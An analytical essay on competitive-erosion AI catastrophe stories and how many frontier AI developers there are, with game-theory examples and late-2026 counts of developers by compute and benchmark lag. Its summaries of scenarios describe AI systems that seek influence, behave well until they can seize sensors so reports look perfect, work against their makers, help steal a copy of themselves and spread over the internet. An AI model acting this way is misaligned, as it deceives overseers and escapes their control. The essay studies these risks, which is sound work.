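# How many frontier AI developers the competitive-erosion stories assume, and how many there are

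## The stories, the actors in them and why their number matters

Competitive erosion is the gradual loss of safety margins or human control that occurs when actors who keep them fall behind rivals who do not. It drives a family of catastrophe stories in writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In these stories, firms and states compete, each hands more work and decisions to AI to keep up, and eventually people can no longer steer the institutions they depend on. No single company, government or machine causes the disaster.

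Most of the stories involve many actors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of the ways AI could cause disaster, predicts competition among "many different AI developers". *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes scenarios in which automation spreads through companies in nearly every industry. Yet only a handful of companies, in two countries, build the most capable models. If the stories depend on there being many AI developers, this small number is a reason to think them less likely, but if they depend only on there being many users of AI, the number of developers may make little difference to how likely they are.

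### How control wears away

The chain of events begins when a firm adopts an AI system that does some of its work faster or more cheaply than its staff, and so gains on its competitors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this competitive pressure to spread from routine tasks to investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources. Companies that insist on strict human oversight could then become uncompetitive.

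Delegation also leads to more delegation, because once AI systems set the pace of business, human review becomes the slow step and firms need more AI to keep up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes managers who never mean to give up authority but do so through small, sensible steps, because refusing would cost them money at once. A firm that foresees this can refuse to delegate, but its rivals then take its customers and the process continues. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says participants cede control "because they cannot afford not to". In the last step, dependence on AI becomes too deep to undo, which *Superintelligence Strategy* compares to society's dependence on power grids.

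*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do), notes that this chain can run even if every AI system does what its user intends. Each user wants to keep up with the others, and their combined efforts produce an economy that no longer responds to people. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler soon catches up. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough to stop the process.

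The argument rests on incentives rather than on observed cases of a society completing this process. It also depends on delegation making firms more competitive. A firm that hands its decisions to a system prone to expensive mistakes also falls behind, so as long as such mistakes are common, caution helps a firm compete.

### Developers, deployers and states

Passenger aviation shows why it matters which competitors you count. Two manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus, build most of the world's large jets, while hundreds of airlines fly them and governments certify them. Airlines would undercut one another on fares whether there were two manufacturers or ten, so we can infer little from the number of airlines about how hard the manufacturers compete.

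In AI, the counterpart of the aircraft maker is the frontier developer, an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. The cut-off for "near" is a matter of choice, and a looser one gives a longer list of developers. The counterpart of the airline is the deployer, a firm or state that uses AI models in its work without training frontier models itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same lopsided structure, in which a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affect billions of people.

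Rivalry among deployers affects how much authority people hand to AI, while rivalry among developers affects how carefully they build and test the models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an example of the second kind of harm from aviation. Boeing, rushing to answer Airbus with a more fuel-efficient aircraft, introduced a new flight-control system with inadequate testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. That market had two main rivals, and we can't tell from one case whether ten manufacturers would have done worse. But the case does show how a fault made at one company reaches every customer that buys the product. Bengio and colleagues warn of the same problem when one AI model powers many applications.

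States also compete with one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI. In one of Critch's scenarios, countries with strict rules must loosen them or lose significance, because automated companies move to more lenient places. A state can therefore be both a deployer of AI, through its army or ministries, and the rule-maker that could restrain companies. *Keep the Future Human* points out that if humanity loses control to AI, the American government and the Chinese Communist Party lose control of their countries too.

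The usual terms blur these distinctions. Writers on AI call a world multipolar if several actors hold comparable advanced AI, and unipolar if one actor dominates. A world with three frontier developers of similar strength is multipolar, and so is one with three hundred. In a unipolar world, the dominant developer could still sell to thousands of deployers that compete fiercely with one another. A more exact measure for the upper level is field size (*n*), the number of independent frontier developers.

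### Why developers that prefer safety may still hurry

Game theory explains how companies can end up with an outcome that none of them wants. Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release new models, and each can test its model fully or cut the tests short. The market is worth 100. If both make the same choice, they split it equally. If only one cuts its tests short, it takes 80 and the other gets 20. Each release with shortened tests also carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out the market for both. The expected payoffs are as follows.

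| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 18, B 72 |
| **A is hasty** | A 72, B 18 | A 40.5, B 40.5 |

The 72 is 90 per cent of 80. The 40.5 is half the market multiplied by the 81 per cent chance that neither release goes wrong. If A expects B to be careful, haste earns A 72 instead of 50. If A expects B to be hasty, haste earns A 40.5 instead of 18. A therefore hurries in either case, and B does the same for the same reason. Both being hasty is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Both developers would be better off if both were careful and earned 50 each, but neither can bring that about alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the same structure in general form in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and call it a collective action problem.

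The result depends on the size of the danger. With the same market shares, haste is the only equilibrium as long as each hasty release carries less than a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster. Above 60 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both developers to be careful, because haste would put too much of a developer's own business at risk. Between those values there are two equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. At a 40 per cent chance, A does best to be careful only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that B will be careful too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a far richer model, in which two firms can change speed at any moment. In that model, only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, either racing or restraint can be one at intermediate risk, and only restraint is one at high risk.

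The table also includes a loss that neither developer takes into account. When A hurries and B does not, B's payoff falls from 50 to 18. Of that loss, 30 is market share that A has taken. The other 2 is B's part of the danger, a 10 per cent chance of losing its remaining 20. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls this second kind of loss the hazard externality, which is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores.

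The hazard externality grows with the number of developers. If an industry is worth 300 and a hasty release adds two percentage points to the chance of losing everything, the expected loss is 6. A sole developer bears all of it, one of three equal developers bears 2, and one of six bears 1. If haste would earn the developer 1.5, a sole developer or one of three would hold back, but one of six would go ahead. In Gan's model, too, each of *N* laboratories counts only one *N*th of the hazard that its speed adds.

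Even a sole developer would give too little weight to the harm from a catastrophe, because some of it would fall on people who own no part of the industry. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a typical market failure, because many harms from AI fall on third parties and companies therefore have too little reason to prevent them.

### Four routes from field size to risk

The number of developers could change the danger by affecting how much pressure there is to hurry, how many separate chances there are of an accident, how hard it is to reach an agreement, and how concentrated power becomes.

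More developers could mean more pressure on each. Each takes a smaller share of the hazard into account, as in the example above, and can win customers from more rivals by being early. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, reaches a similar result. Firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts it towards speed. Rivalry can also encourage safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists some ways this can happen: competitors scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

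Having more developers could raise the risk of an accident. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance that at least one did so would be 5 per cent with one developer, 14 per cent with three and 26 per cent with six. But the risks may not be independent. Bengio and colleagues note that models developed separately may process information in similar ways and share vulnerabilities, and if all six would fail for the same reason, six are not much more dangerous than one. Gan considers both possibilities. In the main version of the model, total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many laboratories there are, which excludes this effect and isolates the strategic one. In the other version, each laboratory adds a fixed amount of hazard. More developers also give a hostile state more places from which to steal a model, although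 Forethought adds that a single large project might attract more serious attacks.

An agreement gets harder to reach and to trust as the number of parties grows. The remedy for the two-developer problem is a limit on speed or a safety standard that binds every developer at once. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make companies likelier to cooperate without being forced to: confidence that the others will do their part, large gains from joint restraint, small losses for a company that is careful alone, small gains for one that cheats, and heavy losses if everybody cheats. Adding developers most obviously weakens the first, confidence in the others. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the rest, a developer with one rival can be 90 per cent sure that its rival will comply. The chance that all rivals comply falls to 81 per cent with two rivals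 and 59 per cent with five.

Concentration of power is a reason to prefer a larger field of developers, unlike the other three routes (pressure, accidents and failed agreements), because a few people could come to control everyone else. Forethought examines the extreme case, a merger of all Western AGI projects into one. Racing among Western projects would probably decline, but fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems. Insiders could also more easily build secret loyalties into a model and use it to seize power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also warns that small groups could use AI to lock in their control over society, perhaps permanently.

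The conflict extends to the deployers. Competing developers sell better systems sooner, to more people and at lower prices, and Forethought values this because it leaves the rest of the world less powerless against the developers. But the erosion stories can only start once every firm has cheap, capable AI.

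## What the stories say about how many competitors there are

Critch's Production Web is the most detailed of the erosion stories. In it, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need or serve humans. Critch tells several versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, changing who does what but keeping the ending. The story is fiction, so its numbers are assumptions, but they do show which steps of the mechanism need many actors and which would work with two or three.

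### The Production Web, step by step

Version 1a begins with AI researchers publishing a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning, which a single team could do. "Various competing tech companies" then use it to build management assistants, programs that study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. These companies are the story's nearest equivalent to frontier developers. Critch doesn't say how many there are, and the phrase could mean three or thirty. Since the algorithm is public, they would struggle to keep newcomers out.

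The many competitors in this story are the companies that adopt the assistants, which would number many thousands across a whole economy. The assistants spread through companies in nearly every industry and replace managers, in some firms up to the chief executive. Companies that don't automate begin to fall behind. But the pressure on any one firm comes from its direct competitors, so an industry with only two firms could produce it if one of them automates first.

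The story does need a wide range of industries. Automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company, whose robots can build almost anything. The group can run without outside help only once its members make everything they use. Critch lists five kinds of company, and in principle one of each could be enough.

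A single company in the web then develops an engineer-assistant that can upgrade the management software. This customer is now improving its own tools, and the original suppliers lose any control they had over how it uses them. Within a few years, most companies in the web have no human workers.

The remaining steps concern the people who might have stopped it. The companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts that judge companies by consumer welfare see cheap goods and find no harm. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't. For the story to end this way, every government able to stop the web has to fail. With more governments, it is more likely that one of them acts, but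 the companies also have more places to go.

Critch explores that second possibility in version 1c, where institutions try to adapt. Some banks automate to keep up with the flow of transactions, and regulators demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract production web companies, and their economies boom. One such country could be enough to make the others relax their rules too, if it has room for the factories. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

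Version 1b reverses the order of automation, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. A faster version, 1d, has one supplier, CoinMart, which releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Outside developers use the software to build autonomous organisations that make deals with human companies. There are five of these organisations by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Near the end, three of them divide the Earth into sectors and cover it with factories.

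### Why stopping one company would not be enough

Critch calls the pattern behind all these versions a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. It is robust because it recovers if somebody interferes with one participant, as the group walking to the restaurant does. It is agent-agnostic because participants can swap roles. In the walking group, whoever is at the front chooses the path, and that person may change several times along the way.

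He attributes the robustness to a control loop in which competition rewards faster producers and removes slower ones. This corrects any departure from the trend, such as one company's decision to keep its human managers. The result is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and whether banks automate or lose their role to digital currencies.

This is why Critch expects little from shutting down a single company or aligning its AI (making the AI do what the people it serves want). Somebody else would take its place. He still sees value in giving every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what that level is.

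Critch's argument depends on a substitute being available for whoever stops. There are plenty of substitutes for a deployer, but whether there is one for a developer depends on how many developers there are and how far behind the next one is. If a single developer held a secret algorithm, closing that developer would cut off the supply of new tools until somebody else repeated the work. If one of five developers were closed, its customers would go to the other four. His reasoning works almost as well for five developers as for fifty, unless one of the five is years ahead of the rest. In version 1a even a single developer would be replaceable, because the researchers have published their algorithm.

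### The numbers in the other stories

Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) has a similar ending but no AI developers. Alexander imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. An automated investment fund comes to own the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change makes sense for a company seeking profit. A monopolist would also have reason to make these changes, but a company with rivals is less free to refuse them.

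The smallest closed loop in Alexander's essay has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots and the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and between them they could cover the universe in both. Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident, because companies are started to sell things to people, or to sell to other companies that do. He is more confident that as more automated companies pursue shareholder value, it becomes likelier that some of them cause harm that regulators can't reach. He also thinks AI would probably become superintelligent in a laboratory before such an economy could grow, in which case the number of companies would hardly matter.

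Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote two of the best-known competitive-erosion stories. In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and these gradually displace the goals people actually have. Companies, investors, police forces and legislatures all follow their own measures. Countries that slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. Attempts to fix the problem eventually run into "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". These optimizers are automated systems rather than companies, and a single developer's model could be running in all of them.

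In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while doing so helps them gain influence, and stop once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Copies of one model seem more likely to fail together than models from fifty separate developers, so this part of the story may become more plausible as the number of developers falls. Christiano adds that if AI improves fast enough, the same basic problems would occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

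The two main competitors in his later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), are the United States and China. Machine learning systems run factories, finance and military procurement. People can no longer follow what the systems do, so they judge them by results and add auditors, cameras and sensors whenever something goes wrong. Eventually the systems take over the sensors, and every report looks perfect while people lose control or die. For a long time people could have shut everything down, but the United States could not do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and it had no agreement with China to stop together. Christiano doesn't say how many AI developers there are, and the deadlock would be the same whether each country had one or twenty.

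*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI into six types by who is accountable for them. The first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from AI "built by a diffuse collection of creators". Taken literally, that requires many developers, but one of the paper's examples has only a single algorithm. In it, scientists release a free program that uses public data to answer questions about people. Employers use it to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested within a year. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. Police use the same program to choose suspects, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse. Thousands of users produce the harm, and nobody is in charge of it.

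The same authors retell the Production Web and reduce it to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping its users.
2. Institutions hand over control, because automated institutions work faster and prefer to deal with one another.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down.
4. The closed web has no commercial reason to protect people and becomes harmful.

The number of developers doesn't appear in any of the stories. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the number of people involved in causing a catastrophe isn't a variable in *TASRA*. Critch and Russell offer one real case, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. A trading company that writes its own algorithms is both a developer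 and a deployer, so we can't tell from this case whether the number of developers or the number of deployers mattered.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, comes closest to asking what would happen with a single supplier. In a story he calls "highly improbable", a laboratory named OpenMind discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage anyone from developing an alternative. Its trustworthy researchers then shape nearly every AI agent in the world.

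In the story Hendrycks finds more realistic, natural selection shapes the agents instead. That requires agents to vary, to pass on their traits to later versions and to spread at different rates. Users supply much of the variation. For example, one company tells its agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agents not to get caught. The less scrupulous company's agents have more options, so they tend to do better, and other companies copy them. Hendrycks expects many kinds of agent because specialists outperform generalists, mixed groups make better decisions and varied populations cope better with change. But these are mostly reasons to expect many versions of AI, which one developer could produce by adapting a single model. His clearest reason to expect more developers is that armed forces will want their own large AI projects.

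Kulveit and colleagues also say the competitive pressure falls on the users of AI, both companies and states. Two rival companies or two hostile states would be enough to create it.

### A story that counts developers

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is unusual in making the number of developers one of its premises. The organisation's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had one dominant American company. The new one has three, OpenBrain, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and the second and third are only a month behind the first. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's model for it.

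The American companies put speed first because any that slowed down would lose to the other two. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning in readable text because it finds misbehaviour harder to catch when the reasoning is opaque. It falls behind and, within months, switches to opaque reasoning after concluding from research at NeuroMorph that the change is safe.

The central danger in this scenario is a hostile AI rather than slow erosion. OpenBrain's Agent-4 works against its makers, helps hackers steal a copy of itself and later posts itself all over the internet. Competitive pressure then matters again, among states. More than a dozen governments start using Agent-4 because they fear the United States will otherwise leave them behind.

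The scenario describes three effects of a close race between several developers. Companies have more reason to neglect safety. They also release powerful models sooner, which may reduce the danger because the public sees what AI can do and demands more caution. Finally, they produce a greater variety of models, with uncertain results. Suppose each developer has a 30 per cent chance of building an aligned model, independently of the others. With three developers instead of one, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 30 to 66 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails also rises, from 70 to 97 per cent. Having more developers is therefore safer only if an aligned model can contain a misaligned one. In the scenario, containment partly works, and humanity keeps the Earth but loses three-quarters of the rest of the universe to the hostile AIs.

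The author gave the race itself little weight as a difference between the two scenarios because the lone leader in *AI 2027* already devoted only 3 per cent of its computing power to alignment, which left little safety work for competition to remove.

The table sets out the numbers in each story. The last column covers the developers of the AI itself.

| Story | Actors whose number matters | Number stated or implied | Step that needs the number | AI developers |
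|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ascended Economy?* | Automated companies | Two for the smallest loop, nearly all companies in the full story | Trading without humans | None mentioned |
| *What failure looks like* | Automated systems and states | Millions of systems, several states | Resisting correction, leaving cautious states behind | One is enough if progress is fast |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | States | Two | Preventing either from stopping alone | Not stated |
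| Production Web, versions 1a to 1c | Companies and countries | Companies in nearly every industry, at least two countries | Automating to keep up, closing the web, loosening rules | "Various", so at least two |
| Critch and Russell | Institutions that use AI | Many | Handing over control, failing to agree on a slowdown | One algorithm in one story, several companies in the other |
| Hendrycks | Versions of AI agents and the users who adapt them | Many | Selection of agents with weaker constraints | Several expected |
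| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies and states | At least two rivals of each kind | Penalising those who keep people in charge | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project | AI developers | Four | Discouraging a slowdown, widening the range of models | Three American, one Chinese |

### If five developers supplied everyone

Few of these stories require many developers, though most require many deployers. If five developers supplied every company and government in the world, the phrase "various competing tech companies" would still describe them. Alexander's battery company would still save money by replacing its staff, and Hendrycks's users would still adapt their agents. The United States and China would still be deadlocked as long as each had access to at least one of the five developers.

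But five companies would now supply the technology to its thousands of users, and they could refuse to sell some kinds of delegation. For instance, they might build their software so that a person has to approve every large contract. Such a limit would also bind a deployer's competitors, so the deployer would not fall behind them as it might if it alone promised to limit delegation.

But customers can change suppliers. Suppose human approval adds 2 per cent to a company's costs. If all five developers require it, every company bears the same cost and none falls behind. If one developer drops the requirement, its customers can undercut other companies, which gives those companies a reason to switch to that developer. Agents that don't need approval could then spread quickly. If they started with 1 per cent of business, and the ratio of their share to the rest grew by 50 per cent each quarter,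 they would handle half of all business in just under three years.

The limit therefore fails if even one developer drops it, so the number of developers matters. If each has a 10 per cent chance of dropping the limit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 10 per cent with one developer, 41 per cent with five and over 99 per cent with fifty. On these figures, five is much better than fifty but still far from safe. The true odds could be better if the developers watch one another, or worse if the first to drop the limit leads the others to do the same.

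Users could also bypass the suppliers. A large company might build its own tools, as one does in the Production Web, or run a stolen or freely released model. In the AI Futures Project scenario, any government with enough computing power can run Agent-4 once copies are on the internet, even if OpenBrain objects. The developers may not want strict limits either, since those that charge for use earn more when their customers delegate more.

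The stories give little evidence about whether developers could keep their safeguards under competitive pressure. Hendrycks lets users choose their agents' constraints and doesn't discuss a group of developers that refuses to allow this. Elaris gives up its readable reasoning within months, but that is one fiction author's choice. A small field clearly does make a common rule easier to apply. Critch observes that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group to change its plans than to persuade one member to leave it. Five developers would be far easier to assemble than every company that uses AI, though someone would still have to persuade them.

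### Could companies with aligned AI compete safely?

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano raised an objection that applies however many companies there are. The automated companies in the Production Web are supposed to work for their shareholders. If their AI systems did so, competition would still determine how the companies produced things, pushing them to automate, trade with one another and reinvest heavily, but the shareholders would decide what to do with the proceeds. Shareholders running out of food or oxygen would tell their enormously productive companies to supply some. If the companies failed to, Christiano argued, their AI was misaligned in the ordinary sense, and there was no need to blame the way the companies interacted.

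Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to give ruthless competitors much of an advantage. In his example, one owner reinvests 95 per cent of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99 per cent. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. With steady compound growth, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument.

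Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them. The system may even warn that its decisions will drift away from the board's wishes, but the board accepts this because other boards are doing the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Small failures also accumulate, so a process that is 99.99 per cent reliable at each step has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Critch saw the root problem as a failure to bargain, since the companies could all have agreed to keep the meetings.

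Christiano was not persuaded. He saw a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants as a central example of misalignment. He also did not see why people who cared only about power would outcompete people who cared about human welfare and also reinvested their money. Critch answered that the second group would often invest in the most ruthless companies, or copy them, as the easiest way to keep its influence. Christiano asked why those companies would be ahead to begin with, and they left the question open.

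Christiano has the stronger economic case, because Critch never identifies a lasting advantage that comes from neglecting people. But Christiano's objection is reassuring mainly for owners. People without shares would depend on taxes, charity or political power, and a company could serve its shareholders faithfully while working to weaken all three.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, extended the objection to governments. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of the coming disaster, and a handful of powers could then force a slowdown. By his figures in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. With so few powers involved, they could strike a bargain, and they were rich enough to afford it. He added that this could change if AI allowed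 small companies and countries to match them. Critch was less confident that the great powers would avoid a race to the bottom.

By the end of the discussion, Critch had accepted a suggestion from Rohin Shah, another participant, that the Production Web is plausible only if both alignment and coordination fail. If they are right, thousands of competing companies that rely on five models might be reasonably safe or in serious danger, depending on how carefully those models were made. The number of developers could therefore matter a great deal to these stories if it affects how much care each developer takes, even though most of the stories leave it out.

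## How many frontier developers there have been since 2023

At the start of December 2026 there were three, about seven, or at least eleven frontier developers, depending on how far a company's models can trail the best model and still count. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on the AI industry, has no formal criteria for which companies count as near the frontier, and its company database omits Alibaba for lack of data. A claim that there are "about five" frontier developers therefore means little without the criteria used to count them.

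### Computing power and the legal thresholds

One way to identify frontier developers is by who has the most computing power, since the best models take enormous numbers of chips to train and run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five developers that Epoch believes had the most in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI and now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). It measures each developer's computing power in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, so a newer chip that works 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s.

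The estimates are rough. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power, so Epoch estimates the others from spending, press reports and what it knows about data centres. Google and Meta are the hardest to estimate because much of their hardware runs advertising systems or serves outside customers, and neither company publishes the split. The list also includes only developers based in the United States. Epoch attributes this to knowing the American industry better, and would in principle include Chinese laboratories that compete with fewer chips.

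Two laws set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to make a single model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

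An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and 40 per cent of that is a reasonable working speed. At that speed, ten thousand H100s would cross the European threshold in about a month. SpaceXAI, the smallest of Epoch's five, could cross the Californian threshold in five days with its whole fleet. All five have probably crossed it, and all five have the required revenue. Developers rarely publish their training totals, so outsiders can't say with confidence who else has crossed it.

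A compute threshold can also pick out the wrong companies. Training takes roughly six operations per token (a fragment of text) for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet it was DeepSeek-V3 that caught up with a leading model, finishing within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a scale that SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, built from four tests.

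### Months behind the best model

A capability rule avoids that problem. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lagged behind proprietary ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, he found that the two leading open-weight models were Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo was at a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

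With a three-month limit, Moonshot misses the cut-off by two days. It would have qualified on 4 November, when it released Kimi's weights and its lag was 64 days. A company's lag grows by a day each day until it releases something better, so a company near the cut-off can drop out of the count even if nobody releases a new model.

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were within the three-month limit on any reasonable reading. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and compiles the index Raschka used, also publishes a separate Intelligence Index for comparing current models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked the Anthropic model of that name first, with 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Google's newest model 61 points, which put it third, behind the best models from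 Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's leading model had scored 58 three weeks earlier, so Google was only weeks behind.

SpaceXAI and Meta are harder to date, but both probably fall within a six-month limit, judging by one test of long office assignments. In August, Artificial Analysis rated SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 at 1577 on this test, on a par with Claude Fable 5. By late October, Grok 4.7 had reached 1638 and Meta's Muse Wonder 1659, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Fable 5's level was not quite six months old at the start of December. This inference relies on a single test, though, and changes to the test between August and October could invalidate it.

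Four more companies are within twelve months of the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in October matched the cybersecurity abilities the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. DeepSeek's newest model tied with GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index that month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Alibaba 54 points behind the leader in March 2026 in the Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Under the Arena's formula, that gap means voters prefer the leader about 58 per cent of the time. The last of the four is Mistral, of France. In coding tests Amazon (2026) ran to introduce Ergo, Mistral Large 4 scored close to Claude Opus 4.8, which belongs to the generation before Anthropic's current models.

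Microsoft is hard to place in any of these brackets. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, but it is not among Epoch's five or the 16 developers in Artificial Analysis's main comparison chart.

| Rule | Count in late 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months of the best public model | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Most computing power, end of 2025 | 5 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
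| SB 53, large frontier developer | Probably 5, perhaps more | The same five; others unconfirmed |
| Within six months | About 7 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon, and probably SpaceXAI and Meta |
| EU AI Act, more than 10²⁵ operations | At least 6, probably 10 or more | The five with most computing power, Nvidia, and others that publish too little to confirm |
| Within twelve months | At least 11 | The seven above, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral |
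| In Artificial Analysis's comparison chart | 16 | Ten of the eleven above (not Amazon), Nvidia, Tencent, Xiaomi, InclusionAI, Reflection, Thinking Machines |

The count depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of months. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60 per cent of it came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. With the same models, the gap between the best closed one and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Days earlier, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) had reported Kimi in second place on the old version, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google.

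*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions that are already public. On the private tests, Moonshot and Amazon could both drop out of the group within six months of the frontier, leaving about five companies, all of them American. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking skill, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

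All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and Google at first offered two of its autumn models only to selected users. Followers are therefore probably further behind the leaders' best internal work than the published lags.

### The effective number

A head count gives a company with 600,000 chips the same weight as one with 1.7 million. The effective number of developers corrects for this. It is the number of equal-sized developers that would give the observed concentration, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the figures for the end of 2025.

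| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
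| Total | 6,127,000 | | | 0.222 |

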